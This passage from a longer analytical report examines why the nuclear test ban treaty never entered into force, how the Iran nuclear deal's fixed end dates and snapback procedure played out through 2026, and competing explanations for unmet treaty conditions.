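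Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, who moderated the talks on entry into force, held an evening session on 26 June. Weston reportedly told Ghose that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. When de Icaza asked whether delegations could accept the strict article in the May draft, only India refused, although several others would have preferred a more flexible one. President Clinton then raised the matter with the British prime minister at a summit in Lyon. The British government told Weston to make concessions, but too late to affect the outcome.

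The final text of 28 June replaced the 37 station hosts with 44 states. Each had taken part in the Conference on Disarmament as a member on 18 June 1996, and each appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors. The wording excluded Iraq, as the United States wanted. It included North Korea, which had joined the conference on 17 June, the day before the cut-off.

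In August India proposed that any 65 ratifications should bring the treaty into force, but repeated that it would not sign without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also warned that it would block any text whose entry into force depended on India. The entry-into-force article stayed the same, and India blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which voted to adopt it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, notes that this was an unusual route for a disarmament treaty.

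### Who insisted, and why

Koplow names China, Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the core group behind the strict rule. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Pakistan would not accept limits that India escaped, and Egypt took the same position on Israel.

Russia's reasons are harder to establish. A former US official told Johnson that Moscow had privately suggested that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five sign a treaty among themselves and open it to others. If that is true, Russia could have accepted a treaty without India, Israel and Pakistan. Few negotiators in Geneva knew of the suggestion.

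Britain had the most elaborate theory of how a strict rule would bring India in. It expected the rule to reassure Pakistan, which could sign knowing that the treaty would not bind it before India. India would then dislike being alone outside the treaty enough to join. This failed at once. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September but refused to sign until conditions in its region changed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. The analyst George Perkovich had warned the parties in June that making the treaty depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to join.

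The United States disliked the strict rule but did not fight it for long. It used the issue as leverage in talks with China and Russia over inspections, then decided in July that reopening the text could mean losing the whole treaty. US officials hoped that international pressure would eventually bring in the remaining states. Most negotiators expected a delay of a few years at most.

### Whether another trigger would have worked

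By the end of 2008, 148 states had ratified. The table applies the rejected rules to the ratifications that states have actually made.

| Rule | Who proposed it | Met by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30, 60 or 65 states | Japan; Australia and Indonesia; India in August 1996 | Yes, by 2008 at the latest |
| The full list, or 75 states after five years | Ramaker | Yes, unless a conference had voted against it |
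| 40 states including the five | Sweden | No: China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| Waiver conference once the five have ratified | United States | No, for the same reason |
| 65 of 68 nuclear-capable states | Iran | No: at least nine are missing |
| The eight alone | Britain | No: six are missing |

The comparison is rough, because a different rule would have changed how governments behaved. Even so, every rule that required the five to ratify would have failed, so the length of the list is only part of the problem. Egypt, Iran and North Korea, three of today's nine holdouts, are among the 36 states that served to disguise the eight.

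A treaty that any 65 states could have brought into force would have bound Britain and France, and Russia too once it ratified in 2000. But most of its other members had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had nothing to test. Weston was right that such a treaty could have missed the countries that mattered. It is unclear whether those countries would have joined later. The chemical weapons treaty suggests some would have, but India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970.

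### The wait since 1996

The United States was the first country to sign. President Clinton used the pen John F. Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

Nobody could warn senators that the test ban would take effect without the United States, because Article XIV made that impossible. Such a warning had helped the chemical weapons treaty two years earlier. The lack of this argument was probably not decisive, since opponents had substantive doubts about whether small tests could be detected and whether US weapons would stay reliable without testing. The Obama administration promised to try again but concluded it did not have the votes.

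Indonesia ratified in February 2012, bringing the Annex 2 total to 36. No Annex 2 state has ratified since. The total fell to 35 in November 2023, when Russia revoked the ratification it had given in 2000 but remained a signatory. President Putin presented this as matching the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified.

Russia revoked its ratification, which showed another weakness of requiring a long list of states to ratify. Years can pass between the first ratification and the last, and a state that has ratified may change its mind in the meantime. Because the treaty was not in force, Russia needed only a domestic law and a notification, rather than having to leave through the treaty's withdrawal clause.

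States outside Annex 2 have continued to ratify. According to the CTBTO, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, which completed the treaty's membership in the Pacific. Such ratifications strengthen the case that nearly every government regards testing as unacceptable, but they do not bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

### Threats to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Trump said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people took Trump to mean explosive tests, and others missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did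 not clarify what he meant.

The Associated Press reported in August 2026 that Trump had also accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. Early in 2026 the US government alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive.

Putin responded on 5 November 2025 that Russia did not plan to depart from its treaty obligations but would act if the United States or another party tested. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium on testing, according to Taisiya Zakharova's (2026) report for the state broadcaster Vesti, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*. As of October 2026, neither country had announced a test. The Arms Control Association expects that a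 US test would meet strong opposition from Congress and the public, and that other countries would test too if it went ahead.

### What the nine holdouts are waiting for

Few of the nine states have published a formal condition for ratifying. Much of the table therefore relies on what Johnson inferred in 2009 and Koplow reported in 2017, and some positions may have shifted since. Russia's position comes from *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.

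| State | Signed? | Position on ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No clear condition; some observers expect it to follow the United States |
| Egypt | Yes | Appears to be waiting for Israel, and perhaps Iran |
| India | No | Demanded a timetable for nuclear disarmament in 1996 |
| Iran | Yes | No clear condition; can point to Israel, Egypt and the United States |
| Israel | Yes | Supported the treaty in 2016 but set no date; worried about inspections at its Dimona nuclear site |
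| North Korea | No | No known condition |
| Pakistan | No | Waiting for India; offered India a two-way test ban in 2016 |
| Russia | Yes | Blames the United States for keeping the treaty out of force |
| United States | Yes | Needs 67 votes in the Senate, which has not voted again since 1999 |

Pakistan's position depends on India's, and Egypt's depends on Israel's. The positions of Russia, China and possibly Israel depend on that of the United States. US ratification could therefore lead several other states to ratify, but India's demand concerns the disarmament of all the nuclear powers, and nothing suggests that North Korea would follow anyone.

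States also lose little by waiting to ratify. Johnson observes that Iran has had "a degree of cover" from the other states that have not ratified. This is also true of most of the nine, because each can correctly say that its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force.

### What works without entry into force

Two months after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build its monitoring system, because the treaty requires the system to be ready on the day of entry into force. The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

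By January 2017 the commission had certified 288 of the 337 facilities, according to Koplow. Its budget for 2016 was about 128 million dollars, and its head estimated the cost of the whole network at around a billion. When North Korea tested in 2006, the system was about 60% complete, and some 20 stations detected the explosion even though it was small. The Arms Control Association considers the network more effective than the negotiators expected. It also provides tsunami warnings and tracked the radioactive gases released by the Fukushima accident in 2011.

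The network has gaps in holdout states. China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan were slow to set up the stations planned for their territory or unwilling to send data from them, and Iran stopped transmitting in 2007. Funding is also uneven. By 2007, 42 signatories had never paid their dues, and in 2017 a US senator proposed restricting the American contribution.

Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has also stopped testing, and North Korea has not tested since 2017. The table gives Koplow's figures, with North Korea's updated. Counts vary because states sometimes set off several devices at once.

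| State | Tests | Most recent test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | September 1992 |
| Russia (Soviet Union) | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |

By this count, countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before the treaty opened for signature and ten in the three decades since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the Annex 2 states that never signed, conducted all ten.

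The treaty does not fully explain why testing stopped. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped before the negotiations began, at the end of the cold war, when they had less need for new designs. But France and China kept testing during the talks and stopped as the treaty neared completion. China announced its moratorium after a last test on 29 July 1996, although other governments had feared it would keep testing until the treaty entered into force. The prospect of the treaty probably influenced both countries' decisions to stop.

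Signatories must also not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. In September 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, jointly recognised that a nuclear test explosion would do so, and the UN Security Council endorsed the statement. An explosive US test would therefore contradict the position the United States took in 2016. Some lawyers argue that the long delay has weakened the duty, and no court has ruled on the question.

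### What does not work

On-site inspection is the most important measure that is unavailable until the treaty enters into force. Under the treaty, a party could request an inspection of a suspicious event, which would go ahead if at least 30 members of the organisation's executive council voted for it. The United States accepted that threshold late in the negotiations to secure China's signature. The commission has trained inspectors and held exercises, but cannot send anyone to inspect a suspicious event. The treaty's procedures for consultation and settling disputes are not fully available either.

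The Lop Nur allegation shows a drawback of the treaty not being in force. Seismic stations can detect a very small event but be unable to tell whether it was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Inspectors on the ground might find evidence that settled the matter, although much of it would have decayed after six years. The Arms Control Association proposes that the nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures at their test sites in the meantime. Campaigners suggested the same in 2005, and some governments called it premature.

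The moratoria are weaker than the treaty would be because they are national policies, which a president can reverse without notice. Russia's ambassador told the Security Council in 2016 that moratoria could not replace a legally binding ban. Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

### Ways round Article XIV

The negotiators' one remedy was to let states that had ratified ask for a conference on speeding up ratification if the treaty was not in force three years after opening for signature. Canada proposed the conference as a political meeting, and Ramaker assured India that it could not waive the ratification requirement or impose sanctions. Governments have held these conferences regularly since 1999 to urge the holdouts to ratify and encourage support for the monitoring system. They decide by consensus and cannot change the list of states that must ratify.

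Provisional application would go further. Austria proposed it during the negotiations, but the United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to impose an inspection on an unwilling state. In 2009, Johnson drafted a short protocol that would provisionally apply the whole treaty except Article XIV. It would cover states that had ratified unless they opted out, and states that had only signed could opt in. Johnson saw this as a last resort, to be considered if efforts to win over the holdouts had failed by about 2012.

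The test ban provides for provisional application only to prepare the monitoring system, so the negotiating states, which include most of the holdouts, would have to agree separately to apply the rest provisionally. Johnson thought that a large majority of the states that had ratified could go ahead among themselves, but a holdout could dispute that. Some experts also worry that provisional application would take pressure off the holdouts, since their absence would no longer stop everyone else.

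Koplow's implementing agreement would avoid both Article XIV and the unavailable amendment procedure. It would be a second treaty that incorporates the whole test ban by reference and adds a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Twenty states could bring it into force. Each member could then accept the ban at once, wait a year to see who else joined, or keep waiting for all 44. States could join by signature, without a new ratification, if their own laws allowed it. On-site inspections and dispute settlement would begin among the states that used the waiver.

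The precedent comes from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Reagan administration rejected its rules on deep-seabed mining and urged US allies to stay out. By 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed and was due to enter into force in November 1994 without the rich countries whose companies were most likely to mine. Because the convention's amendment procedure was not yet available, negotiators wrote a separate agreement that gave the United States more say in decisions, removed limits on production and cut the fees for miners. They finished in July 1994, and states began applying the agreement provisionally on the day the convention entered into force.

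The modifications saved the convention, which had 168 parties by 2017, but they did not bring in the United States, the country they were mainly meant to attract. The United States applied the new rules provisionally for four years, then stopped because the Senate had not given its consent.

The test ban's supporters also lack the deadline that the negotiators faced in 1994, which helps to explain why nobody has copied the idea. Had the negotiators done nothing, mining rules that the industrial countries rejected would have taken effect that November. With the test ban, inaction leaves the monitoring system running and the moratoria in place. The law professor Gabriella Venturini, whom Koplow cites, thought it highly unlikely that the supporters would take on such a complicated process.

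They would also gain less than it first appears. A second treaty would allow inspections in countries such as Germany and Japan, which nobody suspects of testing, but not at Lop Nur or any other test site in a state that stayed out. It would create two groups of members with different rights and a dispute over who pays for what. Koplow acknowledges these problems and would prefer that the holdouts ratify. The former US negotiator Thomas Graham has instead suggested a binding Security Council resolution, which could cover every state, but China, Russia and the United States could each veto it.

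## 2015 to 2025: the Iran deal's fixed end dates

Most restrictions in the Iran nuclear deal had an end date, so few of them could last indefinitely just because a required vote or finding never happened. Under the deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in July 2015. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions.

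The two sides accepted a fixed term before they negotiated the limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under their 2013 interim deal, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*, the final stage would last "for a period to be agreed upon". Under the 2015 text, successful implementation would lead the other governments to treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

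The deal was a political agreement, and it calls Iran's nuclear measures "voluntary". But the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal six days later, contains decisions that every UN member must carry out. These include the date the UN's restrictions end and a procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions.

### The calendar

The table shows the main stages of the implementation plan in *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* gives the calendar dates of the first three.

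| Stage | Date | What was to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | The deal takes effect and governments prepare to carry it out |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA verifies Iran's first steps, and the UN, the EU and the United States lift most nuclear-related sanctions |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 at the latest | The EU lifts most of its remaining nuclear sanctions, the US government asks Congress to end its own, and Iran's government seeks ratification of a stronger inspection agreement |
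| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Resolution 2231 ends, the Security Council closes the Iranian nuclear file, and the EU ends its last nuclear sanctions |

Implementation Day depended on Iran completing a specific list of steps, such as removing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran met this condition within three months, and sanctions relief took effect when the IAEA verified the steps. Iran's task was much smaller than the inspection that had to precede the North Korean reactors.

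The nuclear limits had their own end dates, counted from Implementation Day.

| Length | Limit on Iran |
|---|---|
| 8 years | Almost no manufacture of advanced centrifuges |
| 10 years | No more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges installed at Natanz, its main enrichment site |
| 15 years | Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, a stockpile of no more than 300 kg, and no enrichment at its Fordow site |
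| 15 years | No reprocessing of used fuel and no new heavy-water reactors |
| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| No end date | No nuclear weapons, and no work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive |

Uranium enriched to 3.67% is suitable for power reactors, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. Resolution 2231 also kept UN restrictions on arms sales for five years and on ballistic missile transfers for eight, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

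Under these dates, the special procedure for restoring UN sanctions would expire in October 2025, but Iran's enrichment limits would continue for more than five years after that.

### Transition Day and the Broader Conclusion

Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day, or when the IAEA reported that it had reached its "Broader Conclusion" about Iran, "whichever is earlier". The Broader Conclusion is a formal finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities.

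To make that finding, the agency has to establish that Iran has diverted none of its declared nuclear material and has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can check declared material by measuring it and comparing the results with a country's records. Undeclared activity is much harder to rule out because it could be anywhere in the country. The IAEA normally reaches the Broader Conclusion only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally from Implementation Day.

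The finding was a lift condition with a backstop date. It could bring sanctions relief forward, but relief was due by October 2023 even without it. This also gave Iran a reason to cooperate with inspectors, although the incentive shrank as the date approached. A favourable finding could have brought relief forward by seven years in 2016, but by only one in 2022.

The IAEA never made the finding. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and inspectors lost much more access after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, describes how the agency lost track of even the uranium Iran had declared, including its highly enriched stock.

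The promises for Transition Day also differed in strength. The EU had to achieve a specific result, which was to "terminate" specified sanctions. The United States had only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate", and Iran's government had only to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, because neither government could guarantee what its legislature would do.

### The US withdrawal and the missed date

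President Trump, who objected to the sunset clauses among other things, withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. These also penalised foreign companies that did business with Iran, so European governments could not bring much trade back by keeping their own sanctions lifted. Iran had been keeping to the nuclear limits but began to exceed them in 2019.

Iran had warned of this response in the deal's text, which says it would treat renewed US sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) reports that the Iranian politicians who negotiated the deal also cite paragraph 36, part of its dispute procedure. They argue that this paragraph let Iran expand enrichment in response while remaining within the deal.

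When Transition Day arrived in October 2023, the EU and the United Kingdom kept the sanctions they had been due to lift. France, Germany and the United Kingdom cited Iran's breaches since 2019, including its growing stock of enriched uranium. Iran called the decision unlawful. It also complained more broadly that it had complied at first but had not received the promised benefits, because the United States left the deal and Europe failed to resist American sanctions.

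Each side was withholding its own performance because the other had failed to perform. Iran has the stronger case on the order of events, since the US withdrew before Iran breached the limits. But the Europeans had stayed in the deal, and by 2023 Iran was far outside the limits they had lifted sanctions to obtain.

Although nobody disputed that the date had arrived, the EU sanctions remained because European governments had to act to end them and chose not to. The UN's missile restrictions lapsed on the same day because the Security Council had fixed their length in advance, and extending them would have required a new decision. A date for lifting a restriction therefore gives much less assurance if the government that imposed it still has to act to lift it.

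### How snapback works

Snapback is a procedure that restores lifted sanctions without a new agreement. Resolution 2231 sets it out in three steps:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the earlier sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
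3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the sanctions from six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia or China could therefore block a resolution imposing new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the Council instead votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States can veto the continuation. The sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, so Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to stop them, as UN News (2025) explains.

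The state that makes the complaint also certifies it. It needs no finding from the IAEA, and the Council promised only to take into account the views of the states involved.

A successful complaint also cancels the end date. Under paragraph 9 of the resolution, the ten-year termination, which would close the Iranian file, does not happen if a participant has already brought back the old sanctions through a snapback.

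Any participant could complain about any other, but the only penalty was sanctions on Iran. If Iran had used this procedure against the United States in 2018, it would have risked restoring the sanctions on itself. Iran could respond to the US withdrawal only by complaining through the deal's other procedures or by reducing its own compliance.

In 2020, after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that withdrawing from a "non-binding political arrangement" could not change its rights under a binding resolution, which named it as a participant. Most Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return. The resolution did not specify whether a state that left the deal remained a participant.

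### August to October 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, they argued that Iran was enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The IAEA had reported that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 300 kg at 3.67%.

Snapback took 30 days and was available only until 18 October, so the three governments had to start by about mid-September or lose the option. They could no longer keep the threat in reserve while they waited to see what Iran would do.

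On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained. It was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia's ambassador called the Europeans "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no legal, political or procedural reason for snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

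China and Russia then proposed a "technical" extension of the deal's ten-year term to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for negotiations. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September by the same margin. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia as the four in favour. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, at midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

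According to FDD (2025), a Washington research group critical of the deal, the restored measures included an asset freeze, arms and missile embargoes, and bans on nuclear trade and all uranium enrichment. The deal had allowed enrichment up to 3.67%. Snapback had no intermediate option, such as restoring the deal's own limits or only some of the sanctions.

Termination Day came three weeks later, on 18 October 2025. China, Russia and Iran hold that snapback was invalid, that all of Resolution 2231 therefore expired that day as planned, and that the Council has finished with the issue. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the European procedure a "clear abuse of process". The three European governments, the United States and most other Council members hold that snapback cancelled the termination, restored the old sanctions and left the rest of the resolution in force.

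The text favours the Europeans. It requires only that a participant believe there has been significant non-performance. The drafters could have barred complaints from states that had broken their own promises, but they did not. Iran's objection still has some moral force, since the Europeans had withheld the relief due in 2023.

### The position in late 2026

The sanctions returned without a vote in their favour, but enforcing them requires votes and appointments that Russia and China can block. Snapback revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to report violations. The committee works by consensus. In April 2026 China and Russia rejected the proposed experts and opposed updates to the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

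The dispute has spread to the Council's other work. In March China and Russia held up the Council's monthly programme because it included a briefing on the revived committee. The United States, which held the presidency, convened the briefing anyway, and members approved the agenda by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions. The vote was procedural, so no member could veto it. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the Council still had not agreed who would chair its committees for the year.

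On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a US resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven Security Council members voted for it. The veto ended the panel, which had never had any members, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In October, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States had responded by seeking a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

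Governments disagree about whether the UN sanctions are in force. States that accept snapback can still enforce them, and states that reject it can trade with Iran without admitting a breach. The drafters ensured that no veto could stop the sanctions from returning, but left the appointment of monitors to the Council's usual procedures.

War has made a settlement harder to reach. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum giving them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. The period ended on 17 August without an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). In remarks published on 6 December, Iran's foreign minister said that "the path of diplomacy is not closed" but asked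 Washington to meet seven demands or take steps to build trust. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Dates or behaviour

Critics of the 2015 deal wanted its restrictions to end when Iran's behaviour justified it, or not to end at all. Republicans in the United States objected that the Obama administration had relaxed sanctions without securing the permanent dismantlement of Iran's nuclear programme. The caps on enrichment and stockpiles would have ended after 15 years even if Iran had waited them out without changing its aims. The deal's preface states that the programme is expected to grow to a commercial scale.

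Defenders replied that Iran would not have signed without dates. The 2013 interim text supports them, as does the later account of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Khamenei said he had opposed even the ten-year timeline as too long. He had reason by then to distance himself from a failed deal, but nothing suggests he would have preferred an indefinite one. In return for the dates, Iran also made major concessions. Steven Miller, an arms control scholar at Harvard, observes that no other state in the history of non-proliferation had willingly accepted as many constraints or as much transparency.

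The deal took some account of Iran's behaviour. Good conduct could have brought Transition Day forward through the Broader Conclusion, and until October 2025 a complaint about Iran's conduct could restore sanctions. The critics' objection is strongest for the years after that, when the enrichment limits would still have been expiring but the special procedure for restoring sanctions would have ended.

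Lifting the restrictions only after a Broader Conclusion would have met that objection, but Iran would have had no assurance that they would ever end. The finding requires confidence that nothing is hidden anywhere in the country, and new intelligence could reopen the question at any time. If the United States and Europe had judged Iran's behaviour themselves, the decision would have belonged to the governments most reluctant to lift the restrictions.

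The US withdrawal prevented a test of either view. Iran was far outside the main enrichment limits years before they were due to expire, so nobody can know what it would have done when they ended in 2031. Critics can point to how quickly Iran reached 60% enrichment, and defenders to the fact that it kept to the limits until after the United States left. The timing suggests that the withdrawal, rather than an approaching end date, set off the breaches. But the sunset clauses, which had helped to secure Iran's agreement, were among Trump's reasons for leaving and weakened support for the deal in Washington.

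In 2025 the United States demanded that Iran dismantle its enrichment programme permanently. Iran refused, and the June attacks came while the two governments were still negotiating.

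## Competing explanations of why the conditions went unmet

Observers interpret the unmet conditions in three ways. Some blame the drafting, especially rules that let one state hold up all the others. Others think the governments that refused had reasons no wording could have overcome. A few deny that the provisions failed, because governments changed their conduct even though the conditions went unmet. Each account fits some cases well and others badly.

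### Blaming the text

The argument that the drafters were at fault rests mainly on the test ban treaty. Koplow calls it "largely unprecedented and highly unfortunate" to make a treaty depend on the unanimous assent of 44 such different states. Johnson thinks the clause kept the treaty from operating and reassured only its opponents. Johnson adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably never have taken effect if in 1968 it had required every state with nuclear capabilities to join first, because China and France refused to join until 1992.

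A treaty that needs every listed state to ratify can fail even when each state is very likely to do so. If 44 states decide independently and each has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10%. If 42 ratifications were enough, the treaty would have about a 62% chance of entering into force, which is the sum of the chances that no state stays out (0.105), that exactly one does (0.242), and that exactly two do (0.274). Under the unanimity rule, each state's chance would have to exceed 98% before the treaty was more likely than not to enter into force.

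The actual ratifications do not fit this model. Only 35 of the 44 states (80%) now have a ratification in place, so a rule requiring 95% of them (42 states) would have left the test ban seven short. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, nine or more holdouts would occur about once in 3,600 attempts. If each had an 80% chance, even the looser rule would be met less than 1% of the time.

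States do not decide independently either. Pakistan is waiting for India, Egypt apparently for Israel, and China perhaps for the United States. If the 44 states instead moved in eleven blocs of four, each with a 95% chance of ratifying, all of them would ratify about 57% of the time. Requiring only 42 states would not improve those odds, because one bloc's refusal would remove four states. A small allowance for holdouts therefore helps less the more closely states' decisions are linked.

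The rule may also have changed some of those decisions. Ramesh Thakur, who advised the New Zealand government on disarmament in the early 1990s, argues in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, that India was willing to let others adopt the treaty until negotiators made entry into force depend on India. Thakur thinks the clause hardened India's nuclear policy, and recalls warning at the time that a cornered India might respond with tests, as it did in 1998. The order of events only partly supports his argument. By Johnson's account, an Indian government reportedly authorised tests in mid-May 1996, before the chairman's draft of 28 May added a list of required states, although proposals to include India had circulated for months. The clause probably explains India's veto in Geneva better than the tests.

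A better clause might have been possible. Johnson concludes that China, Russia and Britain would have accepted something a little less rigid. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, helped to organise a late appeal to the White House. He heard afterwards that Britain had agreed to a better provision if anyone could negotiate one, and that France was considering a change, but nobody had called the Russian government. The White House decided it could fix the clause later.

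The same negotiators did much better on what the treaty should ban. Britain and France at first wanted an exemption for safety tests of existing weapons, and the five nuclear powers spent more than half the talks discussing which very small explosions to allow, but they ended up banning explosions of any size. Johnson credits the scientists and campaigners who supplied technical arguments for a total ban, and public anger at France's decision to resume testing in 1995. Campaigners only became active on entry into force in mid-1996. The great powers' preferences evidently did not decide every outcome, and the strict entry-into-force clause resulted partly from neglect and a deadline.

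Drafting explains less in the other cases. The three-quarters rule for lifting the whaling ban mattered, since a bare majority called the ban unnecessary in 2006. But under simple majority voting, the ban might have ended that year and returned by 2018, when the majority had changed sides. In the North Korean deal, a start date for the inspections would have removed one deadlock, but it would not have stopped the secret enrichment programme or won over the deal's opponents in Washington. Article VI has no trigger that better drafting could fix, and its wording is vague because of what the nuclear powers wanted.

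### Interests and domestic politics

If interests decide the outcome, a strict clause mostly reflects governments' reluctance to let a promise take effect, which leads them to ask for conditions they expect to go unmet. Governments that want the promise to take effect find a way to make that happen.

The test ban talks are good evidence for this. India asked for a timetable for nuclear disarmament that the five nuclear powers were certain to refuse. Johnson sees the demand as a way for India to leave the treaty without seeming to oppose disarmament. She suspects that China first asked for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions for a similar reason. By the time China decided to join, its negotiators had defended the exemption so well that influential people at home, especially in the army, thought it necessary.

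Canada helped China draft a provision in the treaty's review article that lets any party ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. The conference must agree by consensus, and the parties must then do the same to amend the treaty. Johnson considers the chance of this remote. The drafters wrote this condition so that China could accept the treaty, and most of them hoped nobody would ever meet it.

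India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, suspected similar motives behind the entry-into-force clause. In July 1996, she said that if some countries insisted on listing India, "then those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force". In a Stimson Center article, Krepon likewise argues that the nuclear powers did not want to rule out renewed testing completely. Johnson is more charitable, because the major powers traded serious concessions to finish the treaty. Few of them seem to have set out to block it. But they lost little when the condition went unmet, which may be why none tried hard to repair the clause.

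*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 arms control agreements to test whether treaty design affects the "ratification gap", meaning the states that have signed an agreement but not ratified it. It examined the number of verification mechanisms, the procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

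Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that design matters little and that domestic politics is probably the main cause. They acknowledge that the claim about politics comes from earlier literature and individual cases, and that their data on the 128 agreements cannot confirm it. They point to the US Senate's two-thirds rule, which they call the highest bar to ratification in any democracy. They add that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to change course. They did the work in a two-day research sprint, and their count of verification mechanisms is a crude measure of how demanding a treaty is.

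The study also does not test the main drafting argument, because it did not examine entry-into-force rules or who controls a trigger, the factors Koplow and Johnson blame. The size of a treaty's ratification gap also does not show whether the treaty is in force. The study lists large gaps for the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty (28%), the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (27%) and the Arms Trade Treaty (25%), all of which are in force. The test ban treaty, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, has a gap of about 5% but is not in force.

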